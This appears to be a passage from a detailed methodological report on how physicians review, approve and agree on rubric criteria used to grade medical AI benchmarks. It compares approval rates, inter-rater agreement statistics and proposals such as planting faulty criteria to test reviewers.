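The same two experts judged the same criteria, and the endorsement rate was 99% or 67% depending on what counted as endorsement. They judged nearly all the criteria medically valid, even though no physician had revised them. A rate above 90% on a general question like "is there anything wrong with this?" is therefore weak evidence that careful physician editing has improved a rubric. The relevance question was more informative. Half of the criteria came from a single model, and half came from a procedure that kept only points on which three models agreed. Each expert found 99.3% of the criteria from the three-model procedure relevant, compared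 with 86.8% and 86.0% of those from the single model.

Physicians can be much harsher. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians could approve, edit or reject model-written ethical dilemmas. They rejected 60 of 110 and edited 24 of the 50 they kept, leaving 26 unchanged. The median edit changed 42% of the words. A dilemma is longer than a criterion and offers more to object to, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But they show that physicians will reject more than half of what they are given if the drafts are rough and rejection is an ordinary option.

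Comparing criteria with guidelines avoids relying on another physician's opinion. *Position* used a language model to check the criteria of HealthBench Professional and found a supporting guideline passage for 881 of the 985 that concerned clinical matters. This check can't replace physicians' endorsement, because a guideline may support a criterion that is irrelevant to the patient in question.

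### What pushes approval up

One reason for high approval is that reviewers usually see finished text. A physician who reads "advises complete rest for two weeks" only has to find it acceptable, which is easier than coming up with it independently. Hisada and colleagues mention that their specialists might have anchored on the original or on the model's draft. A stricter method would be to have the second physician list what a good reply should contain before opening the rubric. An item on both lists has much better support than one the second physician only approved.

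Approving a criterion is also less work than objecting to it. In the Japanese study, reviewers could mark "no issue" and move on, but to flag a criterion they had to provide revised text and a reason. The plan allowed each reviewer 15 minutes per case to read the conversation and a model's response, review about 13 criteria, and judge whether the response met each of them. That is about 35 seconds per judgment with no time set aside for reading, so a reviewer with a vague doubt had good reason not to raise it.

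Finally, in most procedures reviewers judge only the criteria already on the list, so an omission like the ankle rubric's missing check for bone tenderness can go unreported. The Japanese benchmark gained ten criteria that the translated version lacked, nine of them after the specialists had finished, so its later review could fill gaps. But omissions don't lower an approval rate. If reviewers approve all 12 criteria in a rubric that should have had 16, the rate is still 100%. A form could end with a question about what is missing, and researchers could report the number of additions alongside the approval rate.

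None of these studies compared reviewers who worked under different conditions, so nobody knows how many percentage points each of these effects is worth.

### A protocol that allows for doubt

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) describes a procedure that avoids some of these problems. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can search the medical literature and report what it shows about a treatment. Its 65 questions are based on recent Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarize clinical evidence. A script generated the draft rubrics from facts that Gumus, a computer engineer, had extracted from the reviews.

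Physicians mark every criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". If several take part, they work independently and settle their differences in writing before the rubrics become final. If a physician comments without supplying new wording, Gumus drafts it and the physician must confirm it. A log records every decision, and a revised version of the paper is to give the numbers kept, edited and deleted. When the first version appeared on November 27, 2026, the review was under way and Gumus had not yet reported any of the physicians' decisions.

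The "unsure" option matters because a cardiologist may have no grounds for approving or rejecting a criterion about eczema. Without that option, some reviewers who are unsure will probably approve the criterion. Each rubric also has one criterion specific to its question, such as a caveat about dose or follow-up. This criterion counts only once a physician confirms it.

The eventual acceptance rate will depend on how Gumus counts. The draft has 745 active criteria, but that total includes five criteria repeated in all 65 rubrics, and physicians decide on each of those only once. If they keep all five and 80% of the other 420, they will have kept 80% of the criteria they decided on but 89% of the criteria in the benchmark. The first figure better describes the physicians' opinion because it counts each decision once.

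### Planting faulty criteria

The most direct way to test whether physicians' approval is informative is to include some criteria that they should reject. Gumus ran a similar check on the automated grader by giving it an empty answer, which should have met no criteria. In 14 of the first 30 rubrics, the grader marked the empty answer as meeting the criterion that penalises a refusal to help, and Gumus reworded that criterion.

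Faults planted to test physician reviewers should resemble real ones. A criterion that recommends bleach for a sore throat would test only whether the reviewer was paying any attention. Better candidates are a dose that is wrong by a factor of two, a penalty for good advice, a duplicate criterion in different words, or an emergency number from another country. Hisada and colleagues have published their physicians' revision logs, which show criteria before and after correction. Other studies could use some of the uncorrected versions as planted faults. The organisers should tell reviewers that some criteria are deliberately faulty, without saying which or how many, and remove them all before using the rubric. Some rubrics should have no planted faults and others more than one, so that reviewers don't stop looking after they find one.

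Suppose a study like the Japanese one had mixed 60 deliberately faulty criteria in with its 1,020 real ones. The two reviewers flag 65 of the real criteria, as they did in Japan, and a final review confirms that 50 of those are faulty. If the reviewers between them also catch 45 of the 60 planted faults, their detection rate is 75%. The 50 confirmed faults are then about three-quarters of an estimated 67, so about 17 faulty criteria remain in the rubrics. If the reviewers catch only 15 of the 60, the estimated total is 200, and about 150 faulty criteria remain. The approval rate for the real criteria is 93.6% in both cases.

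The estimate assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to notice. If the planted ones are easier, the study will overestimate the detection rate and underestimate the number of remaining faults. Even with 60 planted faults, a detection rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a small study could distinguish attentive reviewers from inattentive ones but not rank two good panels. A study should also report detection separately for each type of fault, because physicians who reliably notice a wrong dose may still overlook a duplicate.

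## How often physicians agree on HealthBench criteria, and where they differ

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas published an analysis of the 60,896 judgments that physicians made using HealthBench's consensus criteria. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, 94.1% of which had exactly two raters. The raters disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

That rate isn't unusual for medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance on breast biopsies overall, but only 48% on atypia, a borderline finding.

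The disagreement rate varies moderately across seven clusters of cases, which seem to follow HealthBench's seven themes. It is highest for context seeking (30.0%), which concerns whether a model notices and asks for important missing details, followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). It is lowest (19.2%) for the cluster called Hedging, which Ravichandran and colleagues describe as responding under uncertainty, although one might have expected uncertain questions to divide physicians the most.

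### The range of 55% to 75%

Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, from the original HealthBench paper. The raw agreement in the data is 77.5%, which is above that range. The two figures are probably on different scales, in which case both can be right. A raw agreement of 55% would be below the roughly 65% expected by chance, and raw agreement varies less than that across clusters, from 70% to 81%.

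The range fits macro F1 much better, because chance for macro F1 is about 0.5. Elsewhere, Borgohain and Mariathas say that macro F1 between physicians runs from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. Three other groups have calculated it from the released judgments. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a family of open medical models, reports 0.672 for all 29,511 cases, comparing each physician with the others who judged the same case. Agnoli and colleagues got 0.681 from a random sample of 3,000 cases, and Hisada and colleagues got 0.728 on 412 cases from conversations that are also in their Japanese benchmark.

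The "55% to 75%" is therefore most likely a range of macro F1 scores written as percentages, though Borgohain and Mariathas don't name the scale. Readers who take it for raw agreement will think that physicians disagree on up to 45% of cases in some part of the benchmark, but the highest disagreement rate in any cluster is 30%.

### Dividing up the variation

The HealthBench paper attributes disagreement to many causes, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations, and physicians' differing specialties and tolerance for risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much each kind of cause contributes. They coded every judgment as 1 for "met" or 0 for "not met" and divided the variance of these numbers into parts. Their model adjusts the overall average separately for each physician and each criterion, and the remainder is whatever these adjustments don't account for.

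| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square roots of these variances show that a typical physician's rate of "met" answers differs from the average by about 7 percentage points, and a typical criterion's rate by about 17. Some physicians are stricter than others, but this has little effect on overall disagreement. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

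The 15.8% describes how often responses meet a criterion, not how often physicians disagree about it. Physicians could agree on every response even if nearly all responses met one criterion and nearly all failed another. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore ran a second analysis with disagreement as the outcome. The criterion explained 3.6% to 3.9% of the variance on three measures of disagreement, and 6.9% in a model that assumes a continuous scale underlies each yes-or-no outcome.

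These percentages sound more negligible than they are. An event that happens 22.5% of the time has a variance of 0.225 × 0.775, and if criteria account for 3.9% of it, the typical difference between a criterion's split rate and the average is

$$\sqrt{0.039 \times 0.225 \times 0.775} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points. One criterion might split physicians on 14% of cases and another on 31%, without either being an extreme example.

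Much of the other 96% may be impossible to explain. With two raters, each case yields a single result, split or not, which depends partly on which two physicians judged it. Suppose physicians never split on half of the cases and have a 45% chance of splitting on each of the others. Knowing exactly which half each case belonged to would explain only 29% of the variance in disagreement. The small shares that Borgohain and Mariathas report for individual features should be compared with a limit of this sort rather than with 100%.

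### What the remainder contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% using terms from *Noise*, a book on inconsistent judgment by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The 2.4% corresponds to "level noise", which occurs when some judges are stricter than others. They assign the remainder to "pattern noise", a judge's individual reaction to a particular case, and "occasion noise", the same judge deciding differently on another day. They also cite research on 6,342 medical students that found about 80% of error variance at the level of individual items, which they call strikingly consistent with their result.

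But the remainder includes real differences between responses as well as noise, because the model has no term for the response. For example, if one response tells a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance and another tells him to wait a week, two physicians may agree that only the first meets the criterion on emergency advice. The difference between the responses still goes into the remainder.

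The split rate reveals roughly how large this part is. When two physicians judge the same case, their answers differ by 1 if they split and by 0 if they don't. The average squared difference is therefore just the share of pairs that split, which is 22.0%. For two independent judgments with the same expected value, the average squared difference is twice the variance, so

$$\text{variance within cases} = \frac{0.220}{2} = 0.110$$

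About 0.004 of this comes from differences in how strict the physicians are, which the table lists in its own row. The other 0.106 is disagreement that falls within the remainder of 0.148. That leaves 0.042, a little over a quarter of the remainder, which comes from differences between cases that the physicians agree about. The following breakdown was calculated for this report from the published figures.

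| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement: strictness of individual physicians | 0.004 | 2% |
| Disagreement: everything else | 0.106 | 58% |
| Agreed differences between criteria | 0.029 | 16% |
| Agreed differences between responses and conversations | 0.042 | 23% |

Disagreement makes up about 61% of the variation in the judgments, rather than the 84% obtained by adding the physician share and the remainder. The other 39% is variation that two physicians have in common, and it is close to the kappa of 0.36 calculated earlier, as expected. Borgohain and Mariathas are still right that most of the variation is disagreement, and that little comes from some physicians being stricter than others. But the match with the medical students is less close than it appears, because part of the 81.8% isn't error.

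Nobody knows how much of the disagreement is occasion noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it could be 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on a finding that pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time.

In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of an AI agent that sorts data from remotely monitored patients by urgency, six clinicians each re-graded 20 of their own cases. Their second grades matched their first 75.8% of the time on average, ranging from 55% to 95% per clinician. Grades from two different clinicians matched 59.7% of the time, so clinicians disagreed with themselves about 60% as often as with each other. HealthBench's ratio could be quite different, because triage has more than two possible answers and each clinician re-graded only 20 cases. Still, I would expect a fair share of the 22.5%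 disagreement to remain if each physician were compared with their own earlier judgment.

 

### Specialty, labels and wording

Borgohain and Mariathas tested several other features that might predict where physicians split, and most of them predicted little.

A language model assigned the conversations to 26 medical specialties. Disagreement varied among the specialties more than chance would produce (p = 0.005), but none of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties was significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction is strict: raters disagreed on 20.8% of 6,011 family medicine cases and 24.1% of 3,331 emergency medicine cases, a gap that would be clearly significant if it were the only one tested and the cases were independent. The specialties probably differ by a few percentage points, with none far from the rest.

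These data provide little evidence on whether physicians agree more when they judge cases in their own field. The physicians are anonymous, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred each one's specialty from the cases that person had judged. The evidence for these inferences was often weak, with an average concentration of only 0.42 on a scale where 1 would mean that all of a physician's cases came from one field. They found no effect (p = 0.40), but acknowledge that they could have missed a real one.

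Adding HealthBench's own labels for each case's theme, category and axis (accuracy or completeness, for example) to the first model reduced the unexplained variance by only 0.12%. This was almost inevitable if, as seems likely, each consensus criterion usually goes with one theme and one axis, because the labels then add little information to the criterion. They accounted for some of the variance previously attributed to the criterion, whose share fell from 15.8% to 10.5%, but could explain little of the difference between cases that share a criterion.

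Wording had a small effect on disagreement. Three language models classified the criteria's statements as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). Physicians split more often on criteria with a higher share of normative statements (p = 0.005), although the three models agreed only moderately on which statements were normative. Across individual cases, a statistical model using this share and two measures of length explained about 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. No feature of a criterion's text could explain more than a few percent, because the criteria themselves account for only that much of the variation. That limit doesn't apply to a comparison across the 34 criteria, where the model explained 19%.

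Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which individual cases would split physicians. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen split case above a randomly chosen unanimous one, so guessing scores 0.5. Simple features such as length, wording and the number of raters reached 0.58. Embeddings, which turn the full text of the conversation, response and criterion into a list of numbers, reached only 0.485. They cite an AUC of 0.78 for predicting experts' disagreement about diabetic eye disease. The text may still contain clues that general-purpose embeddings miss. A split may depend on whether one phrase satisfies one criterion, and a numerical summary of several hundred words can easily lose that detail.

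### Borderline responses

A natural explanation is that physicians agree about replies that are clearly good or clearly bad and split on those in between. Borgohain and Mariathas report such a pattern, using the average share of "met" judgments as a measure of quality. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases where that share was below half and on 1.9% where it was above 94%.

The pattern is partly circular, because the quality measure comes from the same judgments as the disagreement. If every judgment of a response is "met", its raters cannot have disagreed. Physicians who answered at random would produce a similar curve. Two physicians who each said "met" half the time would disagree on 50% of cases, and two who each said it 95% of the time would disagree on 9.5%.

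Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledged the problem and repeated the analysis with a quality score that left out the case in question. They still found the relationship, but it explained 3.0% of the variation instead of 8.3%. Some circularity may remain because the new score uses other judgments from the same conversation.

The idea remains plausible, because one physician may judge that a borderline response meets a criterion where another won't. The ankle reply that recommended ibuprofen "unless you have stomach problems" was borderline on whether it had asked about ulcers. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar type among the low-scoring responses in their Chinese benchmark, in which the advice is broadly plausible but doesn't make its reasoning or decision criteria explicit enough to verify. Testing the idea properly would require quality ratings from people who hadn't made the met/not-met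 judgments.

### Missing information and uncertain medicine

The clearest difference Borgohain and Mariathas found relates to the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. In a separate process, physicians had agreed on a tag for this in each of 711 conversations. These conversations supplied 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
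| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical ambiguity multiplied them by 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). That interval is compatible with a split rate from about 11% to 16%, so medical ambiguity could still have a modest effect in either direction. In another set of tags, covering 3,230 cases, physicians also split more often when the conversation gave too little context (35.3% of cases) than when it gave enough (25.8%).

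The ankle case suggests how this could happen. The man doesn't say whether he takes blood thinners. One physician may think a reply has to ask about them before suggesting ibuprofen, while another may accept a warning. The issue wouldn't arise if he had said he takes none. When the medical evidence itself is unsettled, physicians who know this may find it easy to tell whether a reply acknowledges it.

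However, the differences between tags may reflect differences between the criteria. The three groups in the table have a combined split rate of 19.2%, the same as the Hedging cluster, so the tags probably all come from that one theme. Within a theme, different criteria can apply to different kinds of conversation. For example, one criterion might assess whether a reply asks for missing information, and another whether it answers plainly when nothing is missing. If physicians find the first harder to judge, conversations with missing context will show more disagreement even if the missing context itself doesn't cause it.

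Criteria typically differ from the average by 8 percentage points, so a few of them could account for much of the 15-point gap. The regression Borgohain and Mariathas describe includes the tags but not the criterion. For criteria that occur under more than one tag, comparing each criterion's split rates across tags would help show whether the gap comes from the tags or the criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas recommend closing information gaps in the test conversations as the most promising way to reduce disagreement. Even if the gaps are the cause, closing them all might make HealthBench a worse test of how a model would treat real patients, who often leave out something important when they ask about their health. Noticing such omissions is one of the abilities HealthBench is meant to test.

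### Whether better criteria would help

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that "better rubrics or automated triage alone will not move the ceiling". The ceiling is the limit that physicians' disagreement sets on how closely any grader, such as GPT-4.1, can match them. Their main evidence about rubrics is that the identity of the criterion explains little of the disagreement, but this doesn't show that better rubrics wouldn't raise the ceiling.

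Their analysis compares 34 existing, physician-approved criteria with one another. It can show how much the better ones differ from the worse ones, but not what would happen if someone rewrote them all. If every criterion had the same weakness, such as not stating how much is enough, physicians might disagree equally often on all 34. Differences between criteria would then explain none of the disagreement, even though fixing the weakness might remove a lot of it.

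Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the remainder is so large because particular responses are ambiguous with respect to particular criteria. Clearer wording could reduce this ambiguity. For example, the ibuprofen criterion could state whether a warning counts as asking, which would settle the borderline reply. Their analysis counts such disagreement in the remainder, so a small share for the criterion doesn't show how much of it better wording could prevent.

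Their discussion of limitations also favours rewriting the criteria. When they let each physician have an individual tendency on each criterion, that term accounted for more than half of the criterion's 15.8% share of the variance, or about 0.014. The split rate is twice the variance, so if these tendencies reflect different readings of the text, they would account for about 3 of the 22 percentage points of disagreement between pairs. Some of the 0.014 may instead reflect which responses each physician happened to receive.

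Few experiments have tested rewording directly, and the closest one used models. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 799 HealthBench cases with the original criteria and with reworded versions. Rewording every criterion did not detectably change how well the models' majority verdict matched the physicians' majority. Rewording only the five criteria that had most divided the models lowered macro F1 by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

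These results show that rewording by a model isn't always an improvement, but they don't show whether it helps physicians agree, because the physicians judged the responses only under the original wording. Han and Kim also excluded ties. When a case has two raters, every disagreement is a tie, so the experiment left out nearly all the cases on which physicians had disagreed.

Other evidence suggests that written guidance can greatly improve agreement when graders had little before. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, model graders rated the severity of test items. Without a rubric, two graders from the same model family reached a kappa of 0.177. With a rubric that defined three grades and included worked examples and a four-step procedure, two graders from different families reached 0.662. Because the graders also changed, the rubric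 may not explain the whole improvement, and models may respond to instructions differently from physicians.

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared two AI systems and primary care physicians in simulated consultations. For ten scenarios that two patient actors had each completed, rankings of the three on narrow, case-specific items were fairly consistent, with rank correlations from 0.545 to 0.915 across categories (1 means an identical order). Broad ratings varied more, with poor reliability for qualities such as explaining information clearly. Part of this difference could be because it is easier to check whether someone asked about a symptom than whether they explained it well.

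A randomised experiment could answer the question for HealthBench. Half the physicians would judge responses using the original criteria, and the other half would judge the same responses using clarified ones. The researchers would then compare how often physicians in each group disagreed. Repeating some cases would also measure how often physicians contradict their own earlier judgements.

### The criteria outside the test

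Physicians agreed that the consensus criteria were worth using, but they did not always agree on whether a response met them. Some descriptions make the criteria sound easier to apply than they are. Inspect Evals refers to 34 behaviours "with strong physician agreement", and Zhang and colleagues call the criteria "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters".

Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI summaries with HealthBench rubrics, and 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were case-specific. The 22.5% split rate applies only to the type that made up the other 15%.

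Agreement on the case-specific ones could be better or worse. A criterion that names a drug and a dose leaves less room for interpretation than one about hedging appropriately. On the other hand, physicians have more opportunity to disagree when responses meet a criterion about half the time. Among criteria for accuracy and completeness, Google's summaries met 91% of the consensus criteria but only 43% of the case-specific ones, according to GPT-4.1 as the grader. If physicians judged criteria with a 43% "met" rate at the same kappa of 0.36, they would split on

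$$2 \times 0.43 \times 0.57 \times (1 - 0.36) \approx 0.31$$

or 31% of cases. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, since nothing guarantees that kappa would stay the same.

Model graders behave differently on the two types of criteria. *MeditronFO* compares scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b under two graders. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B gave it 6.9 points more on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader, but 6.4 points less on the consensus criteria. Gemma was more lenient on case-specific criteria and stricter on consensus criteria, so its grading on one type would not have reliably predicted its grading on the other.

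## How often physicians agree when criteria are written for a single case

Three studies from 2026, two in China and one in Japan, directly measured how often physicians disagreed when judging case-specific criteria. They disagreed on about a quarter of the judgments in two of the studies and about a tenth in the third. All three rates are lower than the nearly one-third expected if physicians judged these criteria with the same kappa as HealthBench's consensus criteria.

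### Two groups of physicians in China

For ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians grade the same responses. The first group had 90 members, 80 of them residents, who are still in training. The second had 45 members, of whom 39 were attending physicians and six were more senior, ranked associate chief or chief. Both groups graded 11 models' answers to 250 cases on 30 criteria per case, producing 82,500 matched pairs of judgments.

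Macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 across the 11 models. It was lowest for answers by Kimi K2.5 (0.706) and highest for answers by DeepSeek V3.2 (0.837). The first group marked 51.0% of the criteria as met and the second 54.3%. Because both shares are close to half, a macro F1 of 0.772 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54 and raw agreement of about 77%.

These figures compare one group's answers with the other's, and are not averages over pairs of individual physicians. Checkers in each group may have corrected some mistakes before the comparison. ClinConsensus attaches its criteria to individual cases, but many of them recur elsewhere in the benchmark, and Zheng and colleagues don't report agreement separately for those that occur only once.

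Disagreement was concentrated in certain responses. For the three models with the highest agreement, 5.3% to 6.5% of cases had a macro F1 below 0.6, compared with about 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the disagreements over Kimi's responses had been spread evenly across its cases, only about a tenth of them would have been below 0.6.

Zheng and colleagues attribute many of the low figures to responses that are broadly plausible but leave something implicit, such as when to call an ambulance, which drugs to avoid or when to come back. In one of their two examples, a patient with long-standing diabetes reports chest tightness, near-fainting and a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6's response identified the hypertension and the cardiac warning signs but gave much of its advice only in broad terms. The criteria required specifics, including emergency thresholds and a warning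 against adjusting medication without a doctor. Macro F1 was 0.253 on this response and 0.921 on Grok 4.1 Fast's response to the same patient.

A figure of 0.253 is too low to be ordinary noise, since even random answers would average about 0.5. It could arise if one group marked all 30 criteria as met and the other marked only 10. That would fit the explanation, because in a vague response one physician will repeatedly give credit for implied advice that a stricter colleague won't accept.

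However, each group's graders varied from model to model. Between 21 and 31 members of the second group graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, but only 4 to 12 graded each of the other seven. One or two unusually strict or lenient physicians would affect a small team's results much more than a large team's, so the ranking of models by agreement may partly reflect who graded them. The two examples also can't show how often vagueness caused disagreement.

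### Pairs of physicians in Japan

Hisada and colleagues compared the judgments of individual physicians. For each conversation, two physicians judged one response written by Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6. Their judgments matched on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756.

Raw agreement in the Japanese study is slightly below HealthBench's 77.5%, but the kappa is well above HealthBench's 0.36 because chance agreement is lower. Responses met 48% of the criteria in the Japanese study and 77% in HealthBench, which puts chance agreement at 50.1% and 64.6%, respectively. The Japanese physicians improved on chance by 25.5 points out of a possible 49.9, and the HealthBench physicians by 12.9 out of 35.4.

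The difference is clearest in the "not met" answers. When one HealthBench physician answers "not met", a second agrees only about 51% of the time. Among the Japanese physicians the figure was about 76%, assuming each physician's "met" rate was close to the overall 48%. Failures were common in the responses they read, and some were probably obvious, such as a missing required fact, so the higher agreement doesn't show that they were better judges.

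The 911 criteria are those worded identically for both physicians. Reviewers could revise the rubric while they graded, and another 66 criteria were worded differently. Including these 66 lowers agreement to 74.4%, which implies that the physicians agreed on only about 58% of them. The revisions may have changed what the criteria required, or the criteria that needed revising may have been harder to apply. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that their graders were also editing the rubric, so the figures don't come from an independent panel applying a finished one.

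In the study, two physicians' scores for the same response differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale from 0 (no credit) to 1 (full marks). A typical rubric had about 13 criteria, and a pair of physicians would disagree on about three of them. Even one disagreement can cause a larger gap than the average. In the ankle case, disagreeing on the five-point ibuprofen criterion changes the score by 5/16, or 0.31.

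For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models in the study's main results were 0.34 apart on the whole benchmark. One physician's score for one response is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. Averaging over many conversations helps, because some differences cancel, but it doesn't remove the effect of a physician who is consistently strict.

### Three chief physicians and a reference

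The highest agreement comes from Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark described in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark links every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other source. In the part that physicians graded, a model receives a real patient's laboratory report and has to work out what is wrong and what to do.

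Three chief physicians, none of whom had helped write the rubrics, independently judged DeepSeek-V4-Pro's responses to 159 of these reports against a total of 1,296 criteria. Zhao and colleagues then compared each physician's judgments with a reference built from the other two's, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. The three kappas were 0.83, 0.84 and 0.77, averaging 0.810. Raw agreement averaged 92.3% and macro F1 0.904.

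The average doesn't show the large differences between kinds of criteria. In the following table, the "met" shares are calculated from the published F1 scores, and the other figures are as published.

| What the criterion checks | Judgments | Share "met" | Raw agreement | Kappa, lowest to highest physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying abnormal results | 174 | 83% | 92.9% | 0.67–0.85 |
| Calculating an index or score | 120 | 28% | 96.9% | 0.92–0.94 |
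| Stating the relevant rule and its source | 318 | 12% | 94.4% | 0.64–0.81 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 153 | 49% | 80.2% | 0.48–0.69 |
| Recommending next steps | 234 | 23% | 86.5% | 0.61–0.64 |
| Committing a listed safety error | 297 | 6% | 98.5% | 0.81–0.94 |

Physicians agreed least on whether the response had applied the evidence to the patient. Raw agreement was also the lowest of the six, and the answers divided almost evenly, so lopsided answers don't explain the low kappa. One physician accounts for much of the range, since the other two each had a kappa of 0.69. On recommendations, all three had kappas between 0.61 and 0.64, so the difficulty wasn't confined to one person.

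The overall kappa of 0.810 is also higher than the mean of the six row averages, which is 0.75 when weighted by the number of judgments. The difference comes from pooling the rows. Anyone who has graded a few of these responses knows that they usually identify the abnormal results and rarely commit a listed error, and this knowledge raises the pooled kappa.

### Checkable facts and matters of judgment

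The calculation criteria suggest why some criteria are easier to agree on. A response either contains the right number or it doesn't. The same contrast can be made in the ankle case with two criteria that have the same purpose:

- Advises an examination if the user cannot take four steps
- Advises appropriately on when to have the ankle examined

The chatbot told the man to have the ankle examined if he could no longer take four steps on it. Two physicians can check the first criterion by finding that sentence, and both will mark it as met. To check the second, each has to decide what appropriate advice would include. One may think the four-step rule is enough for someone who is already walking. The other may also want the reply to mention numbness, tenderness over the bone or pain that doesn't improve within a week, and so will mark the criterion as not met. They may agree about what the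 reply says and still grade it differently, because the criterion doesn't define "appropriately".

With the first wording, a strict grader would fail a reply that says "get it looked at if you can't put weight on it" because it doesn't mention four steps, even though the advice is similar. A reply that mentions four steps but ignores numbness would pass. The rubric could list the other warning signs as separate criteria, but that would make it longer.

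The three studies are compatible with this argument but don't test it, because physicians never saw the same requirement written both ways. Zhao and colleagues' calculation criteria differ from their application criteria in subject as well as wording, and physicians may disagree about whether a guideline fits a patient however carefully the criterion is phrased. Their strict writing rules required each criterion to describe one behaviour and its wording to match the certainty of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" were not interchangeable. Agreement was high overall, but there was no comparison group of criteria written without those rules.

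In the Chinese examples, the diabetes rubric asked for specific things, but the groups still disagreed on most of the criteria for one response while agreeing on nearly all of them for another. The criteria were the same, so their wording alone can't explain the difference. Naming a fact in a criterion helps most when the response either states it or omits it. When the response only hints at it, physicians have to decide whether a hint is enough, unless the criterion specifies that.

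Other evidence supports the same conclusion as the ankle example, with similar limits. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google study that broke broad rating scales into larger sets of narrow yes/no questions about responses on diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Agreement between raters rose significantly. A version that dropped the questions irrelevant to each response kept the improvement and took less than half as long as the full set. But the researchers switched from scales to yes/no answers at the same time as they narrowed the questions, so the improvement can't be credited to narrower wording alone.

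Some broad ratings were fairly consistent in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*. Within a single set of general scales, rankings were more consistent for family history and past medical history than for explaining information clearly or addressing the patient's concerns. This comparison is better in one respect, because the format was the same throughout, but it is based on only ten scenarios. The link that Borgohain and Mariathas found between value-laden wording and disagreement is less certain when each of the 34 consensus criteria counts once. The correlation was then 0.31, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073).

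This evidence justifies preferring the first ankle criterion to the second when either would work, but it doesn't show how much a rewrite would increase agreement.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

Differences between these results don't necessarily mean that one benchmark has better criteria or better physicians than another. The table below includes HealthBench's consensus criteria for comparison. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published figures.

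| Study | Each physician or group compared with | Share "met" | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, as described by Borgohain and Mariathas | Another physician | 77% | 77.5% | about 0.36 | about 0.68 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Another group | 51% and 54% | about 77% | about 0.54 | 0.772 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Another physician | 48% | 75.6% | 0.51 | 0.756 |
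| Zhao and colleagues | Reference from other physicians | about 28% | 92.3% | 0.81 | 0.904 |

The second column matters because a reference built from several physicians contains fewer individual errors than one physician's answers, so it is easier to agree with. If each of the four physicians in the study independently made a mistake on 6.6% of criteria, any two of them would agree on 87.7%, but each would agree with the reference on 92.3%, the figure Zhao and colleagues observed. With 28% of criteria met, 87.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.69, compared with 0.81 for 92.3%.

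That is the largest correction this simple model allows. If all the disagreements came from criteria on which any physician's judgment was no better than a coin toss, the reference would be equally random on those criteria, and physicians would agree with each other as often as with the reference. The kappa between two of these physicians was therefore probably between 0.69 and 0.81. That is still higher than in the other studies, but much of the apparent difference could come from the reference.

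The studies also differ in the model responses they used. Zhao and colleagues used a single model, Zheng and colleagues used 11, and Hisada and colleagues used one response per conversation, from one of three models. In a study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians marked whole answers rather than rubric criteria. Kappa between physicians on the same 200 questions ranged from 0.555 to 0.656, depending on which of five models had written the answers. A gap of that size between two benchmarks may therefore have nothing to do with their criteria.

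The studies also differ in how senior their physicians were, and the effect of this is unknown. Zhao and colleagues used chief physicians, while seven of the eight physicians in the Japanese study were board-certified specialists. ClinConsensus compared a group made up mostly of residents with a group that had no residents. If residents read criteria differently from their seniors, agreement between the groups would be lower than agreement within either one, but Zheng and colleagues don't report agreement within the groups.

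The share of criteria met affects each measure differently, as the comparison between Japan and HealthBench shows. HealthBench ranks second of the four by a narrow margin on raw agreement, but last on both kappa and macro F1.

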